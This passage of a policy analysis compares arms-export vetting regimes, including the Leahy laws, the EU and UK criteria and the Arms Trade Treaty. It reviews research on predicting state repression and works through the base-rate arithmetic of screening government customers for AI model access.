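The procedure does not work if the United States sends a government a large consignment without knowing which unit will get it. Congress dealt with this in spending laws for 2020 and 2021, and then permanently in 2022. The State Department must now regularly give the recipient government a list of barred units, and that government must agree in writing not to pass the aid to them. The United States has signed such agreements with many governments. The rule is especially important for large recipients of military financing, such as Egypt, Israel and Ukraine.

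In effect, the recipient does the last stage of screening itself. A ministry that bought AI access for all its agencies would create the same problem, and a provider could likewise list the agencies that may not use its models. But this depends on someone writing the list. The former director said in 2024 that the State Department had never given one to Israel, whose cases go through a special forum and need a decision by the Deputy Secretary of State. In *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers*, McBrien (2026) reported that an internal department review had found a backlog of more than 12 years in assessing allegations against Israeli units. Blaha (2026) called the department's conduct unlawful in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception"*. Eleven senators asked the department to follow one process for every country,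 in a letter released by Senator Van Hollen's office (2025).

### The vetting office since 2025

The office that applied the Leahy laws changed in 2025, though the laws themselves did not. Leahy vetting had been done by the Office of Security and Human Rights, within the State Department's human rights bureau. Secretary of State Marco Rubio proposed dividing that office's staff between a new office for sanctions and reports and another that would oversee foreign aid. Former officials wrote in Just Security's *How the Proposed State Department Reorganization Guts U.S. Human Rights Diplomacy* that it was unclear which of the two would run the vetting. The plan also abolished the bureau's regional offices, whose staff knew the most about reports of abuse. Some estimates put the bureau's total staff loss at 80 percent.

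On 11 July 2025 the department made its final cuts, which affected more than 1,300 employees. Meyer, of the human rights group WOLA, said the changes had "decimated" several bureaus, including the human rights bureau. The *Just Security* article comes from people who had spent decades in that bureau and were obviously attached to it, but its main argument is plausible. Embassies and regional desks have to get along with foreign governments every day, and are often reluctant to follow up on abuses by a friendly army. With fewer independent specialists to challenge them, more findings of "no credible information" might reflect a cursory search.

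### The European criteria

The European Union's Common Position 2008/944 requires member states to assess each application to export military equipment against eight criteria. The EU amended the Common Position in April 2025 but kept this basic structure. The criteria cover:

1. the exporter's international obligations, such as sanctions and arms control treaties;
2. respect for human rights and the laws of war in the destination country;
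3. tensions or armed conflict inside that country;
4. regional peace and stability;
5. the security of member states and their allies;
6. the buyer's attitude to terrorism, its alliances and its respect for international law;
7. the risk that someone will divert the equipment or re-export it under undesirable conditions;
8. whether the purchase fits the country's technical and economic capacity.

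The first four criteria can require a government to refuse a licence, while the others mostly list factors it must consider. The second criterion is the closest to an institutional assessment. It requires a government to refuse if there is a "clear risk" that the recipient might use the equipment for internal repression or for serious violations of the laws of war. Repression includes torture, arbitrary detention and other major human rights abuses.

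The EU's User's Guide tells licensing officers to assess that risk by considering the recipient's past and present record, its formal commitments, and its capacity to ensure that its forces use the equipment lawfully. Officers should ask, for instance, whether the country trains its officers in the laws of war and whether its courts can prosecute serious violations. These questions concern how an institution governs itself, and they are much more specific than OpenAI's references to democracy and meaningful oversight.

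National authorities still make every decision, but when one refuses a licence, it informs the others. Another member state that wants to approve essentially the same deal within three years must first consult the state that refused, and must explain why if it goes ahead. Governments may consider their own commercial interests, but these are not supposed to affect how they apply the criteria. AI companies have no comparable arrangement, so a customer that Anthropic turns down because of its country's surveillance law can apply to OpenAI without either company knowing what the other decided.

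The United Kingdom kept eight similar criteria after it left the EU. Under the December 2021 version, the government will refuse a licence if it determines there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the goods to commit or facilitate internal repression or a serious violation of the laws of war. It also weighs whether the goods would help or harm peace and security overall. The Business and Trade Secretary decides, with advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence.

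British courts can review how ministers apply the criteria. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally in licensing arms to Saudi Arabia for use in Yemen, because it had not tried to decide whether the Saudi-led coalition had already broken the laws of war there. Ministers therefore have to make some finding about a recipient's past conduct when they predict its future conduct. They can still depart from the criteria. In September 2024 ministers found a clear risk that arms exported to Israel might be used in serious violations of the laws of war. They suspended about 30 licences but still let F-35 fighter parts reach Israel through an international supply pool. The High Court upheld that exception in 2025.

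### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty's rules on authorising exports are in three articles. Article 6 bans some transfers outright. A state may not approve a transfer that would violate a UN embargo or the state's other treaty obligations, or if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. These bans apply whatever the benefits of the sale.

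If Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty does not prohibit an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess it objectively. The state considers whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether they could be used for terrorism, organised crime, or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. It must also take account of the risk of serious gender-based violence. It then considers measures that might reduce the danger, such as a joint programme with the importing country. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export. If new information emerges after approval, the treaty encourages the state to reassess but doesn't oblige it to.

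Article 11 deals separately with the risk of diversion, in which weapons end up with someone other than the intended recipient. The exporting state has to assess this risk and consider ways to reduce it, which may include examining everyone involved in the deal, asking for more documents or refusing the export. A separate article is useful because an army that behaves well but guards its warehouses badly could pass the Article 7 assessment and still be a risky recipient.

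The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it would not become a party.

### Clear risk and overriding risk

"Clear risk" and "overriding risk" both refer to future events, but neither has an agreed numerical meaning. The European test requires a clear risk that the recipient *might* misuse the equipment. The risk has to rest on real evidence, but the text does not require misuse to be more likely than not.

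"Overriding risk" is more ambiguous. It could mean a risk that outweighs what the arms would do for peace and security, or just a very serious one. New Zealand has declared that it reads the phrase as "substantial risk". Switzerland and Liechtenstein have said that a state must refuse if harm is more likely than not, even after measures to reduce it. So governments that have accepted Article 7 could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

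Suppose officials estimate a 30 percent chance that a foreign police force with no recorded abuses will use armoured vehicles to crush peaceful protests. They would probably refuse the export under the European test. They would approve it under Switzerland's reading of the Arms Trade Treaty, but might well refuse it under New Zealand's reading. If the vehicles were American aid, the force would pass Leahy vetting because it has no recorded abuses.

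Suppose that another unit killed a prisoner twenty years ago and nobody faced trial, but everyone involved has retired and the unit is now well run. The Leahy laws would still bar it, whereas a European licensing officer could reasonably find no clear risk. A backward-looking test gives officials something definite to check and leaves a government less room to reach the answer it wants. A forward-looking test is better suited to preventing harm, but only if officials can predict it.

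### US policy on arms sales

The executive branch does not apply the Leahy laws to sales, so officials rely heavily on the president's conventional arms transfer policy to assess buyers. President Biden's version, from February 2023, barred officials from approving a transfer if they judged it "more likely than not" that the recipient would use the arms for atrocities or other serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. It also covered arms that would make such violations easier or more likely. This threshold was probably higher than Europe's "clear risk" standard, but much lower than that of the policy it replaced. President Trump's 2018 policy ruled out a transfer only if officials had actual knowledge that the recipient would use the arms for atrocities such as genocide or attacks on civilians. Officials weighed any lesser risk as one consideration among many.

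In April 2025 Trump reinstated the 2018 arms-transfer policy through Executive Order 14268, which aimed to speed up foreign defence sales. On 6 February 2026 he created the America First Arms Transfer Strategy through Executive Order 14383. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026) presents it as building on the April order. According to JD Supra's *New Executive Order, ‘Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy’*, a summary for exporters, decisions will increasingly favour allies and deals that strengthen the American defence industry. The February order does not amend the Arms Export Control Act, so the legal requirements for sales still apply.

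The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues that the 2026 order reverses the priorities of US arms policy by putting commercial aims above strategic ones. For vetting, the more important change was the return in 2025 to requiring actual knowledge that a buyer will commit an atrocity. Officials almost never know this in advance, so the test will hardly ever stop a sale. The 2026 order then gave them more reasons to approve sales, based on what a buyer contributes to American industry rather than how it governs itself.

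Biden's National Security Memorandum 20, from February 2024, also required governments receiving US weapons to promise in writing that they would follow the laws of war and would not arbitrarily obstruct US-supported humanitarian aid. As Just Security noted, the administration published its first, overdue report on those assurances in May 2024. The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025. Biden's 2023 test and his memorandum were both presidential policies, so his successor could remove them within a few months. The Leahy laws are statutes that only Congress can repeal, but they still depend on the executive branch to apply them.

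| Regime | What officials assess | Backward- or forward-looking | Binding or discretionary | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 502B | Country | Backward: a consistent pattern of violations | Binding on paper, rarely if ever invoked | Executive branch |
| Leahy law, State Department | Unit, and any individual trainee | Backward: credible information about a past violation | Binding, with no waiver; aid can resume after effective steps | State Department, usually its specialists |
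| Leahy law, Defense Department | Unit, and any individual trainee | Backward: the same standard | Binding, with a waiver and emergency exceptions | Secretary of Defense, relying on State's vetting |
| EU Common Position | Transaction, in light of the country and end user | Forward: clear risk, judged partly on past record | Binding on member states, with room for judgement | National licensing authorities |
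| UK criteria | Transaction, in light of the country and end user | Forward: clear risk, judged partly on past record | Government policy that courts can review; ministers can depart from it | Business and Trade Secretary |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | Transaction | Forward: knowledge of how the recipient would use the arms | Binding, with no balancing | Exporting state |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | Transaction | Forward: overriding risk after mitigation | Binding, but states interpret the threshold | Exporting state |
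| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 11 | Transaction and the parties to it | Forward: risk of diversion | Assessment is binding; the choice of measures is discretionary | Exporting state |
| US sales policy, 2023 to 2025 | Transaction | Forward: misuse more likely than not | Presidential policy | Mainly the State Department |
| US sales policy since April 2025 | Transaction, and since 2026 the buyer's value to US industry | Forward: actual knowledge of atrocities; lesser risks weighed | Presidential policy, mostly discretionary | Mainly the State Department |

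## Which facts about a recipient predict misuse?

The European criteria and the Arms Trade Treaty require officials to predict how a recipient will behave. If the recipient is a government, the best predictors of misuse are probably how it has treated its people and whether it is fighting a war at home. Independent courts are also a good sign. The evidence is much thinner for several other common criteria, such as corruption, alliances and an agency's own written policies, where the case rests mostly on plausible reasoning.

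Almost all of the research compares countries and measures violence. Researchers mostly rely on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, which cover killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The hypothetical police agency that searched journalists' phones would not show up in these figures unless it also jailed some of the journalists. A provider that uses this research to judge customers has to assume that the governments that hurt people are also the ones that would misuse an AI model. That seems likely, but none of these studies tests it.

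### Predicting repression

Political scientists usually test explanations of state violence by looking for statistically significant correlations. In a large dataset, a factor can be statistically significant and still be nearly useless for telling an abusive government from a decent one. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, Hill and Jones (2014) instead measured how much each factor improved predictions of repression.

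They did this in two ways. First, they started with a statistical model that used only a country's income per person and population, then added other factors and used cross-validation to check whether the predictions improved. Cross-validation means fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Second, they used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and shuffled one factor at a time, so that each country got, say, some other country's score for judicial independence. If the predictions became much worse, the model had been relying on that factor.

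Many causes that scholars consider important did not improve the predictions. *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice*, Hill and Jones's summary of their own work, lists the ones that did: judicial independence, a constitutional right to a fair trial, a common-law legal system, government income from natural resources, and a large population of young people. Openness to trade and the presence of international campaign groups also helped, but domestic facts were generally more useful than international ones.

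After finishing the study, the researchers noticed that they had left out several factors and ran the analysis again. Economic sanctions, an economy built on contracts, and a different measure of judicial independence were all strong predictors. The result for courts suggests that the original finding did not depend on one particular way of scoring judicial independence. The result for sanctions is harder to use. Governments often sanction countries for being abusive, so a vetter who looks at sanctions may mostly learn what others have already concluded.

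Democracy and civil war were also strong predictors, but partly by definition. A government that killed or jailed large numbers of its opponents would soon stop counting as a democracy. Researchers call a conflict a civil war only once it has caused a certain number of deaths, and many of those are likely to be the same civilian deaths they are trying to predict. Hill and Jones concluded that these two findings were of little use for theory or policy. That seems a little too strict for a vetter, since a government fighting a civil war is a risky recipient however scholars define the term. But the overlap does exaggerate how much a vetter could have known in advance. Hill and Jones also acknowledge that their analysis wasn't really forecasting, since they predicted cases they had set aside rather than future events.

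The best predictors also depend on how severe the abuse is. Nordaas and Crabtree (2018) ran a separate random forest for each of the five levels of the Political Terror Scale, a standard rating of state violence. The important variables changed from level to level, and none predicted well across all five. Hill and Jones found that disappearances and illegal executions were harder to predict than torture and political imprisonment because they happen less often. An AI provider is probably more worried about quiet surveillance than about massacres, so it should be wary of predictors that work mainly at the violent end of the scale.

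### Forecasting instability

Even a government that behaves well can collapse and leave its weapons to someone else. The Cato Institute's *2022 Arms Sales Risk Index* (2022) estimates that the Taliban took over at least $7.2 billion worth of American equipment when the Afghan government fell. Forecasts of instability are therefore relevant to diversion, and they try to predict what will happen, which Hill and Jones's study does not.

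*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known model. It covers 1955 to 2003 and distinguishes, two years ahead and with more than 80 percent accuracy, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable. Because instability is rare, a model with that accuracy can still produce many false alarms. According to The Journalist's Resource, the study examined 141 episodes in countries with more than 500,000 people and used only four variables, including infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and regime type, which was the most powerful predictor.

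Goldstone and colleagues sorted regimes into five categories instead of placing them on a straight line from autocracy to democracy: full autocracies, partial autocracies, partial democracies with and without factional politics, and full democracies. The straight-line measures that most researchers use would hide any extra danger in the middle. A vetter who gives a country credit for every step towards democracy could miss it too.

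In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model predicted instability relatively poorly in more recent years, and that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the decline. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A company that built its vetting around a formula from 2010 would be relying on relationships that had already weakened.

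More sophisticated methods have not clearly solved this. In 2016, Muchlinski and colleagues reported that random forests predicted the start of civil wars better than older statistical models. *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* attributes that result to the researchers' mistake of using the same procedure both to tune their model and to measure its accuracy, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. When the test was done correctly, the claimed advantage disappeared.

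Researchers can also make forecasts for areas smaller than a country. For *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman surveyed 242 rural towns and villages in Liberia in 2008, 2010 and 2012, asking residents and local leaders about seven kinds of violence, including riots, murders and extrajudicial killings. They used the 2008 answers to build more than 30 million variations of models of violence in 2010, then collected new data to test them, because with that many attempts some model will fit the old data by luck. Much of this violence had nothing to do with the police or the army, so the findings are of little use for vetting, but the method would work for any supplier that kept track of its customers.

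### Do weapons make a recipient worse?

The evidence so far concerns what recipients are like before they get weapons. Getting weapons might also change how recipients behave. If so, a recipient with a decent record could become more dangerous after delivery, and officials who looked only at its past would underestimate the risk.

Blanton's work linked arms imports by developing countries to more human rights abuse. *Instruments of Security or Tools of Regression* (Blanton 1999) noted that governments in these countries face internal threats far more often than foreign ones. De Soysa, Jackson and Ormhaug (2010), in *Tools of the torturer*, found the same link for imports of small arms between 1992 and 2004. They described the effect as "substantively quite small", but argued that the total harm could be large because small arms also fuel civil wars. The risk was much higher in autocracies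 than in democracies. Pfaff and Brender (2018), in *Still Tools of Repression*, used better data on repression in 176 countries and confirmed the result for autocracies, but got mixed results for democracies.

None of this shows that weapons caused the abuse, because suppliers choose their recipients and recipients choose when to buy. A government already planning a crackdown may order armoured vehicles for it. Weapons would also look safer than they are if suppliers avoided the worst governments, and more dangerous than they are if suppliers favoured threatened allies with brutal armies.

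*Arming the Peace* (Sullivan, Blanken and Rice, 2020) is one of the more careful attempts to deal with this. It covers the ten years after each of 171 internal conflicts that ended between 1956 and 2012, and controls for how each government had treated people before the war. It also uses an instrumental variable to isolate the part of a country's arms imports that is unrelated to plans for repression. The instrument is purchases of weapons that aren't useful against a country's own people, such as anti-submarine systems and air defences. These purchases can predict purchases of weapons that are useful for repression, such as armoured vehicles and artillery, because governments tend to buy both kinds together. They are unlikely to reflect plans for repression, because a government that wants to crush protests has little reason to buy anti-submarine weapons.

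Both arms and military aid were associated with worse repression. Human rights scores for these countries ranged from −2.85 to 1.58, and a country that had received military aid in the past two years scored 0.23 points lower on average. The estimates for arms were similar with and without the instrumental variable. Within a single country over time, the effects were smaller but still statistically significant. When the outcome was the change in a country's score between the first and sixth years of peace, only the effect of arms remained.

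The instrumental variable is clever, but I doubt it removes the whole problem.

Sullivan and colleagues report that governments buy ships and air defences partly out of corruption, military greed and a wish for prestige. A military that can get expensive weapons for those reasons may also be freer to abuse civilians, in which case even purchases of anti-submarine weapons would correlate with repression.

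They found that countries whose leaders faced stronger institutional constraints tended to treat people better, but arms and military aid went with just as much additional repression there as in countries whose leaders faced few constraints. This is their most awkward finding for vetting, because good institutions may lower a recipient's initial level of repression without limiting how much weapons add to it.

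The type of help also matters. In *Military Aid and Human Rights*, Omelicheva, Carter and Campbell (2017) used news reports to count civilians killed each year by state forces or with their support, and compared the deaths with US assistance two years earlier. Countries that bought more American weapons or received more American financing for weapons had more deaths, while countries that sent more officers to American military schools through the International Military Education and Training programme had fewer.

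The training result is suspiciously good. Each additional trainee was associated with about 1 percent fewer expected deaths, which implies that a hundred more would cut deaths by roughly 60 percent. It seems more likely that the United States trains officers from better-behaved armies. A statistical check found no significant sign of such selection except for total military aid, but it considered only whether a country took part in each programme. American military assistance was generally associated with less respect for people's rights when the researchers replaced deaths with a broader index of torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment.

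The figures on democracy support the case against a linear measure. Higher democracy scores were associated with more civilian deaths, except among full democracies (at least 8 on a scale from −10 to 10), which had fewer.

Vetters do not always need to know whether weapons caused the abuse. If a fact reliably identifies dangerous recipients, officials can use it without knowing why it works. However, suppliers can observe misuse of their products only by recipients they approved. If they had refused every country with bad courts, they could not tell from their records whether bad courts predict misuse. This selection problem may be smaller than expected for American arms sales, since Thrall, Cohen and Dorminey (2020), in *Power, Profit, or Prudence*, found no evidence that risk assessments influenced sales.

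### The two indices

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute in Washington, combines many of these facts into one score. Its Arms Sales Risk Index runs from 1 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more risk, and averages six existing indices:

- Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index;
- the Fragile States Index;
- Freedom House's Freedom in the World index;
- the expression and information score from the Human Freedom Index;
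- the Global Terrorism Index;
- a dataset on armed conflict from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo.

Cato's 2022 edition scored Taiwan 14, the United Kingdom 30 and Saudi Arabia 73. These scores look sensible, which is only weak evidence that they predict misuse. Cato chose components that had support in the literature or strong logic behind them, came from credible sources and did not overlap too much. It did not require a component to have predicted misuse, and it does not claim to make precise predictions about particular outcomes.

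The 2022 edition mainly tested whether countries that bought more American weapons became less risky. They did not, which is evidence against the idea that arms sales give the United States influence over buyers. This result does not show whether countries with high scores go on to misuse or lose more weapons than countries with low ones. Trevor Thrall, who helped create the index, explained part of the difficulty in George Mason University's *Analyzing Risk Assessment for Foreign Arms Sales* (2018). He said the United States needed to do more to find out what happens to its weapons after a sale, and that doing so would make risk assessments much more useful.

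Some scores also change for odd reasons. Kuwait's conflict score fell from 100 to 1 when it stopped supporting the Saudi war in Yemen. If all six indices count equally, that change alone would lower its overall score by about 16 points, even if Kuwait governed its own forces as before. In the 2022 edition, many countries' scores dropped sharply because the terrorism index had switched to a new data source, and Cato had to adjust for it.

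The Center for Global Development also measures customer risk, using low income, militarisation and lack of democracy. Its index is meant to predict wars, whereas Cato's puts more weight on corruption and instability. Sullivan and colleagues found no relationship between income and repression in countries recovering from conflict, so an index that includes poverty could be reasonable for predicting war but misleading for predicting torture. Anyone who borrows an index therefore needs to check which harm its designers meant it to predict.

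The Government Defence Integrity Index comes closer to measuring an institution. Transparency International Defence & Security uses it to assess how well a country's defence bodies control corruption in finance, operations, personnel, politics and procurement. Local researchers look at both what the law requires and what happens in practice. The previous edition, with data from 2019 to 2021, covered 77 topics in each country. The 2025 edition will cover about 60 countries, and the first results came out in March 2026.

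Those results show why the difference between law and practice matters. Clamadieu, Ofori-Mensah and colleagues report in *High stakes and weak safeguards* (2026) that most of the 17 African countries in the first group have bodies that are supposed to oversee defence. But governments dominate these bodies and withhold information from them, and the bodies' findings rarely lead to correction. A vetter who only asked whether a country had a parliamentary defence committee would probably pass most of these countries.

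In Transparency International's index, the average score for controls on military operations was 12 out of 100. If most countries are close to that average, this part of the index will not help a supplier choose between them. The index also scores a country's defence sector as a whole, so it cannot distinguish a disciplined brigade from a corrupt one. Transparency International presents the index as a way to find weak controls and press for reform. Using it to forecast misuse would require evidence that countries with low scores misuse or lose more weapons.

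### Ranking the criteria

This list ranks the criteria by how well each predicts harm in the studies above. Those studies did not directly test the last three, so their order is a judgement about plausibility.

| Criterion | Evidence | What it describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past conduct | Strong for countries, anecdotal for units | Country or institution | Units can change, and many abuses never come to light |
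| 2. Current conflict | Strong | Country | Overlaps with the violence it predicts |
| 3. Independent courts | Fairly strong | Country | Tested on past cases, not on future ones |
| 4. Regime type | Fairly strong | Country | Partly true by definition; partial democracies may be worse than they look |
| 5. Legislative oversight | Weak and indirect | Country or institution | Often exists only on paper |
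| 6. Corruption | No direct test | Country or institution | Probably more relevant to diversion than to abuse |
| 7. Written policies | No direct test for agencies | Institution | Easy to write and ignore |
| 8. Alliance | No direct test | Relationship with the supplier | Says little about how the recipient governs itself |

Past conduct comes first because it predicted behaviour even across a civil war. In the study by Sullivan and colleagues, a country's record in the five years before a conflict was closely related to its record in the decade afterwards. A one-standard-deviation difference in the earlier record went with a difference of about 0.34 points in the later score. Renewed fighting lowered the score by 0.59 points. A one-standard-deviation difference in constraints on the leader went with a difference of only about 0.15 points, and the relationship was statistically significant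 in just one of the three main models that included those constraints.

Suppliers still need to read the record carefully, because human rights monitors have become stricter over the decades and a country can seem to get worse when it has only come under closer scrutiny. Sullivan and colleagues used a measure that corrects for this. A vetter comparing an old report with a new one would have to correct for it informally.

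It is much less clear that past conduct predicts misuse by individual units, which is what the Leahy laws assume. According to the Atlantic Council, the United States avoided helping the individuals involved in a massacre in Guinea, but reports of violence by the same unit and others continued. Iraq's counter-terrorism units had a reputation for abuse and sectarian targeting, but improved it after long training that emphasised human rights. These are only two examples, and people who already had a view about vetting could easily find others to support it.

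The United States could have produced better evidence, since researchers could in principle have compared what its Leahy vetting files showed at the time with what the units did next. Between 2002 and 2019 it spent almost $300 billion on security assistance and trained at least a million foreign personnel, according to the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). Yet the Middle East Democracy Center's *U.S. Security Aid Is a Faith-Based Policy* argues that until very recently neither Congress nor the executive branch had made much effort to find out whether these programmes worked overall.

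Independent courts rank above regime type because the evidence for them is less circular. A country can have independent judges and still torture prisoners, so a link between independent courts and less torture gives a vetter new information. The evidence for legislative oversight is weaker because the closest measure, constraints on the leader, covers more than what a parliament does.

Corruption is the most surprising gap in the evidence, since both indices use it and European governments care about diversion. There is a good argument that a corrupt officer is more likely to sell his weapons. The nearest evidence, and one of the few findings about particular military units, comes from Dube and Naidu's study of American military aid to Colombia, which Sullivan and colleagues summarise. Army brigades that received aid passed some of the weapons and ammunition to paramilitary groups, which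 then committed more killings and political assassinations. But the brigades were arming groups on their own side of the war, so a test for bribery might not have caught them.

Written policies may be better predictors than their rank suggests, since a constitutional right to a fair trial was among Hill and Jones's useful predictors. But a constitution is hard to change and courts may enforce it, whereas a police agency can quickly write an AI policy to satisfy a supplier.

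Of all the criteria, alliance has the largest gap between how much it is used and how well the evidence supports it. OpenAI expects to prioritise US allies, and current American arms policy also favours them. There may be good strategic reasons for this, but they are not reasons to expect allies to behave better. Turkey, a NATO member, scored 74 on Cato's index, slightly worse than Saudi Arabia and Egypt.

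The criteria with the best evidence mostly describe countries, but a provider usually has to decide about one institution, whose conduct can differ a lot from the country's overall record. As part of its peace settlement, El Salvador abolished the Treasury Police and the National Guard, which had supplied men for death squads. The new civilian police were more humane, and officers accused of torture or killings faced discipline and prosecution. A supplier could have seen some of this improvement in a national score, but could not have used the score to identify which force to avoid.

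There is even less evidence about private companies, because none of these studies includes a company as an approved recipient. Facts about the country probably still matter, since a firm that wants to resist an order from the security service needs a court that will hear its case. Facts about the firm itself, such as the internal controls that OpenAI requires of its biology customers, have no comparable support. To start finding out whether firms with such controls misuse models less often, OpenAI could record what each customer showed at approval and compare it with that customer's later logs.

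## How many misusers can a screen catch, and at what cost?

Past conduct, civil war and independent courts predict misuse imperfectly, so a provider that screens applicants on them will refuse some honest ones and admit some who go on to misuse the model. If misusers are rare, most of the applicants it refuses will be honest, even if the screen is fairly accurate. Refusing them can still be right if misuse would do enough harm.

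### The arithmetic

The result depends on three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of applicants who would misuse their access, *s* is the share of misusers the provider refuses, and *f* is the share of honest applicants it refuses by mistake.

Suppose 1,000 institutions apply, with *b* at 2%, *s* at 80% and *f* at 10%. (Nobody knows the real figures for AI customers.) Twenty applicants would misuse the model and 980 would not. The provider refuses 16 of the 20 misusers and 98 of the 980 honest applicants, so only 16 of its 114 refusals, or 14%, are right. It admits the other 886, 4 of whom are misusers.

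More generally, the misusers whom the provider refuses make up *sb* of all applicants, and the honest applicants whom it refuses make up *f*(1 − *b*). The probability *P* that a refused applicant would have misused access is the first quantity divided by the total:

*P* = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The screen catches 80% of misusers (*s*), but only 14% of the applicants it flags are misusers (*P*). These two rates are easy to confuse, and they differ because there are 49 honest applicants for every misuser. Flagging 10% of the honest applicants therefore produces far more refusals than flagging 80% of the misusers. The screen is still informative, because that 14% is up from 2% before screening, and the chance that an applicant who passes is a misuser falls to about 0.5%.

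The same screen gives very different results in other pools of applicants. These figures are for 10,000 applicants:

| Base rate | Misusers refused | Misusers admitted | Honest applicants refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 16 | 4 | 998 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 67% |

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined this problem for US security agencies that test their own staff. Its example has 10,000 employees, 20 of them serious security violators, and a test more accurate than a polygraph is likely to be in practice. A test set to catch 16 of the violators would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, so only about 1% of those flagged would be guilty. Flags are much more often correct in criminal investigations, because the police already have reasons to suspect the people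 they test. The council estimated that if a weaker test caught half the guilty, about 81% of the people it flagged would be guilty when half of those tested were, but only 0.4% when one in 1,000 was.

The council concluded that the base rate matters far more than the test's accuracy or how strictly an agency applies it. It added that nobody ever knows the base rate in screening, though rough bounds are possible, and that the rate is lowest for the worst offences. A provider therefore has to define misuse before it can estimate the base rate. Many more customers will break some usage rule than will attack a power grid, and a screen that works tolerably for catching rule-breakers could be nearly useless for catching attackers.

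Facts about countries predict abuse better than most facts about institutions do, so a provider could use them to sort applicants into groups with different base rates of abuse, then examine each institution in the riskier groups more closely. But it shouldn't count the same fact twice. For example, if it puts an agency in a high-risk group because the agency's country has weak courts, it shouldn't mark the agency down again for those courts.

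### When refusal is worth it

Let *H* be the harm a misuser would do with access, and *B* the benefit lost when the provider refuses an honest applicant. The provider should refuse if

*P* × *H* > (1 − *P*) × *B*

The 114 flagged applicants include 16 misusers and 98 honest institutions. If one misuser does 50 times as much harm as one honest institution does good, refusing all 114 prevents 800 units of harm and gives up 98 units of benefit, so refusal is clearly right. If a misuser does only 5 times as much harm, refusal prevents 80 units of harm and still gives up 98 units of benefit, so the provider would do better to admit the whole group. The two choices are equally good when a misuser does about 6 times as much harm as an honest institution does good.

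Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic rule, which is to treat once the probability of disease passes a threshold set by the benefits and harms of treatment. For a provider, the threshold for refusal is 1 / (1 + *H*/*B*). That is about 2% if misuse does 50 times as much harm as legitimate use does good, and about 17% if it does 5 times as much, so a *P* of 14% justifies refusal only in the first case.

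The threshold also shows how someone weighs the two mistakes. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Under President Biden's arms policy, an official who refused a sale only when serious violations were more likely than not would treat complicity in a war crime as no worse than losing a sale to an honest buyer. If "actual knowledge" in President Trump's policy means 99% certainty, an official who refused only when obliged to would treat the lost sale as 99 times as bad as complicity in a war crime. Presumably no official believes this. A demanding legal test may be easier to apply consistently, but it is a poor guide to how much risk to accept.

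The harm and the benefit are both hard to measure, and the people who suffer from misuse are usually not the ones who would have benefited from honest use. A provider should count only the difference its own decision makes. If a refused police agency can download a nearly equivalent model, refusal prevents little harm, and an honest agency loses little. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against letting the same outcome affect both the probability and the harm. A vetter could easily make that mistake by rating an applicant as more likely to misuse a model because the misuse would be terrible.

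### Stricter tiers for more capable models

Under the decision rule, a provider should be stricter about who gets a more capable model only if harm grows faster than benefit as capability increases. A model that finds flaws in power-grid software can do more harm if an attacker gets it, but it's also more valuable to the people who defend the grid.

If harm does grow faster, the provider can refuse applicants on weaker suspicion. Suppose this raises the share of misusers it catches from 80% to 95%, and the share of honest applicants it refuses from 10% to 30%. Out of the original 1,000 applicants, it now refuses 19 misusers and 294 honest institutions, which is 3 more misusers and 196 more honest institutions than under the original screen. If misuse is 50 times as bad as honest use is good, the extra strictness prevents 150 units of harm but loses 196 units of benefit, so the provider should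 have kept the looser screen. Tightening is worthwhile only if misuse is more than about 65 times as bad. Comparing the stricter screen with no screen at all would hide this, because in total it prevents 950 units of harm and loses 294 units of benefit.

At the other extreme, the 886 applicants who passed the original screen included 4 misusers and 882 honest institutions. If a capability is so dangerous that misuse is more than about 220 times as bad as honest use is good, the provider should refuse even these applicants. To admit anyone, the provider would need better evidence about applicants or a less dangerous form of access, such as Anthropic's code-scanning service, where customers can't prompt the model.

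Better evidence is preferable to a lower threshold because it can reduce both kinds of mistake. But it takes longer to gather, and the delay hurts a hospital under attack. The National Research Council also noted that the more damage an undetected violator could do, the more reason that person has to try to beat the test. The top tier may therefore attract the applicants who are best at passing.

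### What the Leahy refusal rate can and can't show

In 2011 the State Department vetted some 200,000 units and individuals under the Leahy laws and refused aid on human rights grounds to less than 1% of them, according to the Open Society Foundations' *What the Leahy Law Means for Human Rights*. The organisation cited this figure to answer an American admiral who complained that the law stopped him from training forces he needed. The figure is a good answer to the charge that the law blocks a lot of aid, but it doesn't show whether vetters refused the right units.

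Suppose the vetters refused exactly 1,000 of the 200,000, a refusal rate of 0.5%. That rate would be the same whether they caught every abuser or none. There might have been 1,000 abusers, all of them refused and no one refused by mistake. If there were 20,000, the vetters missed at least 19,000 of them. All 1,000 refusals could also have been mistakes.

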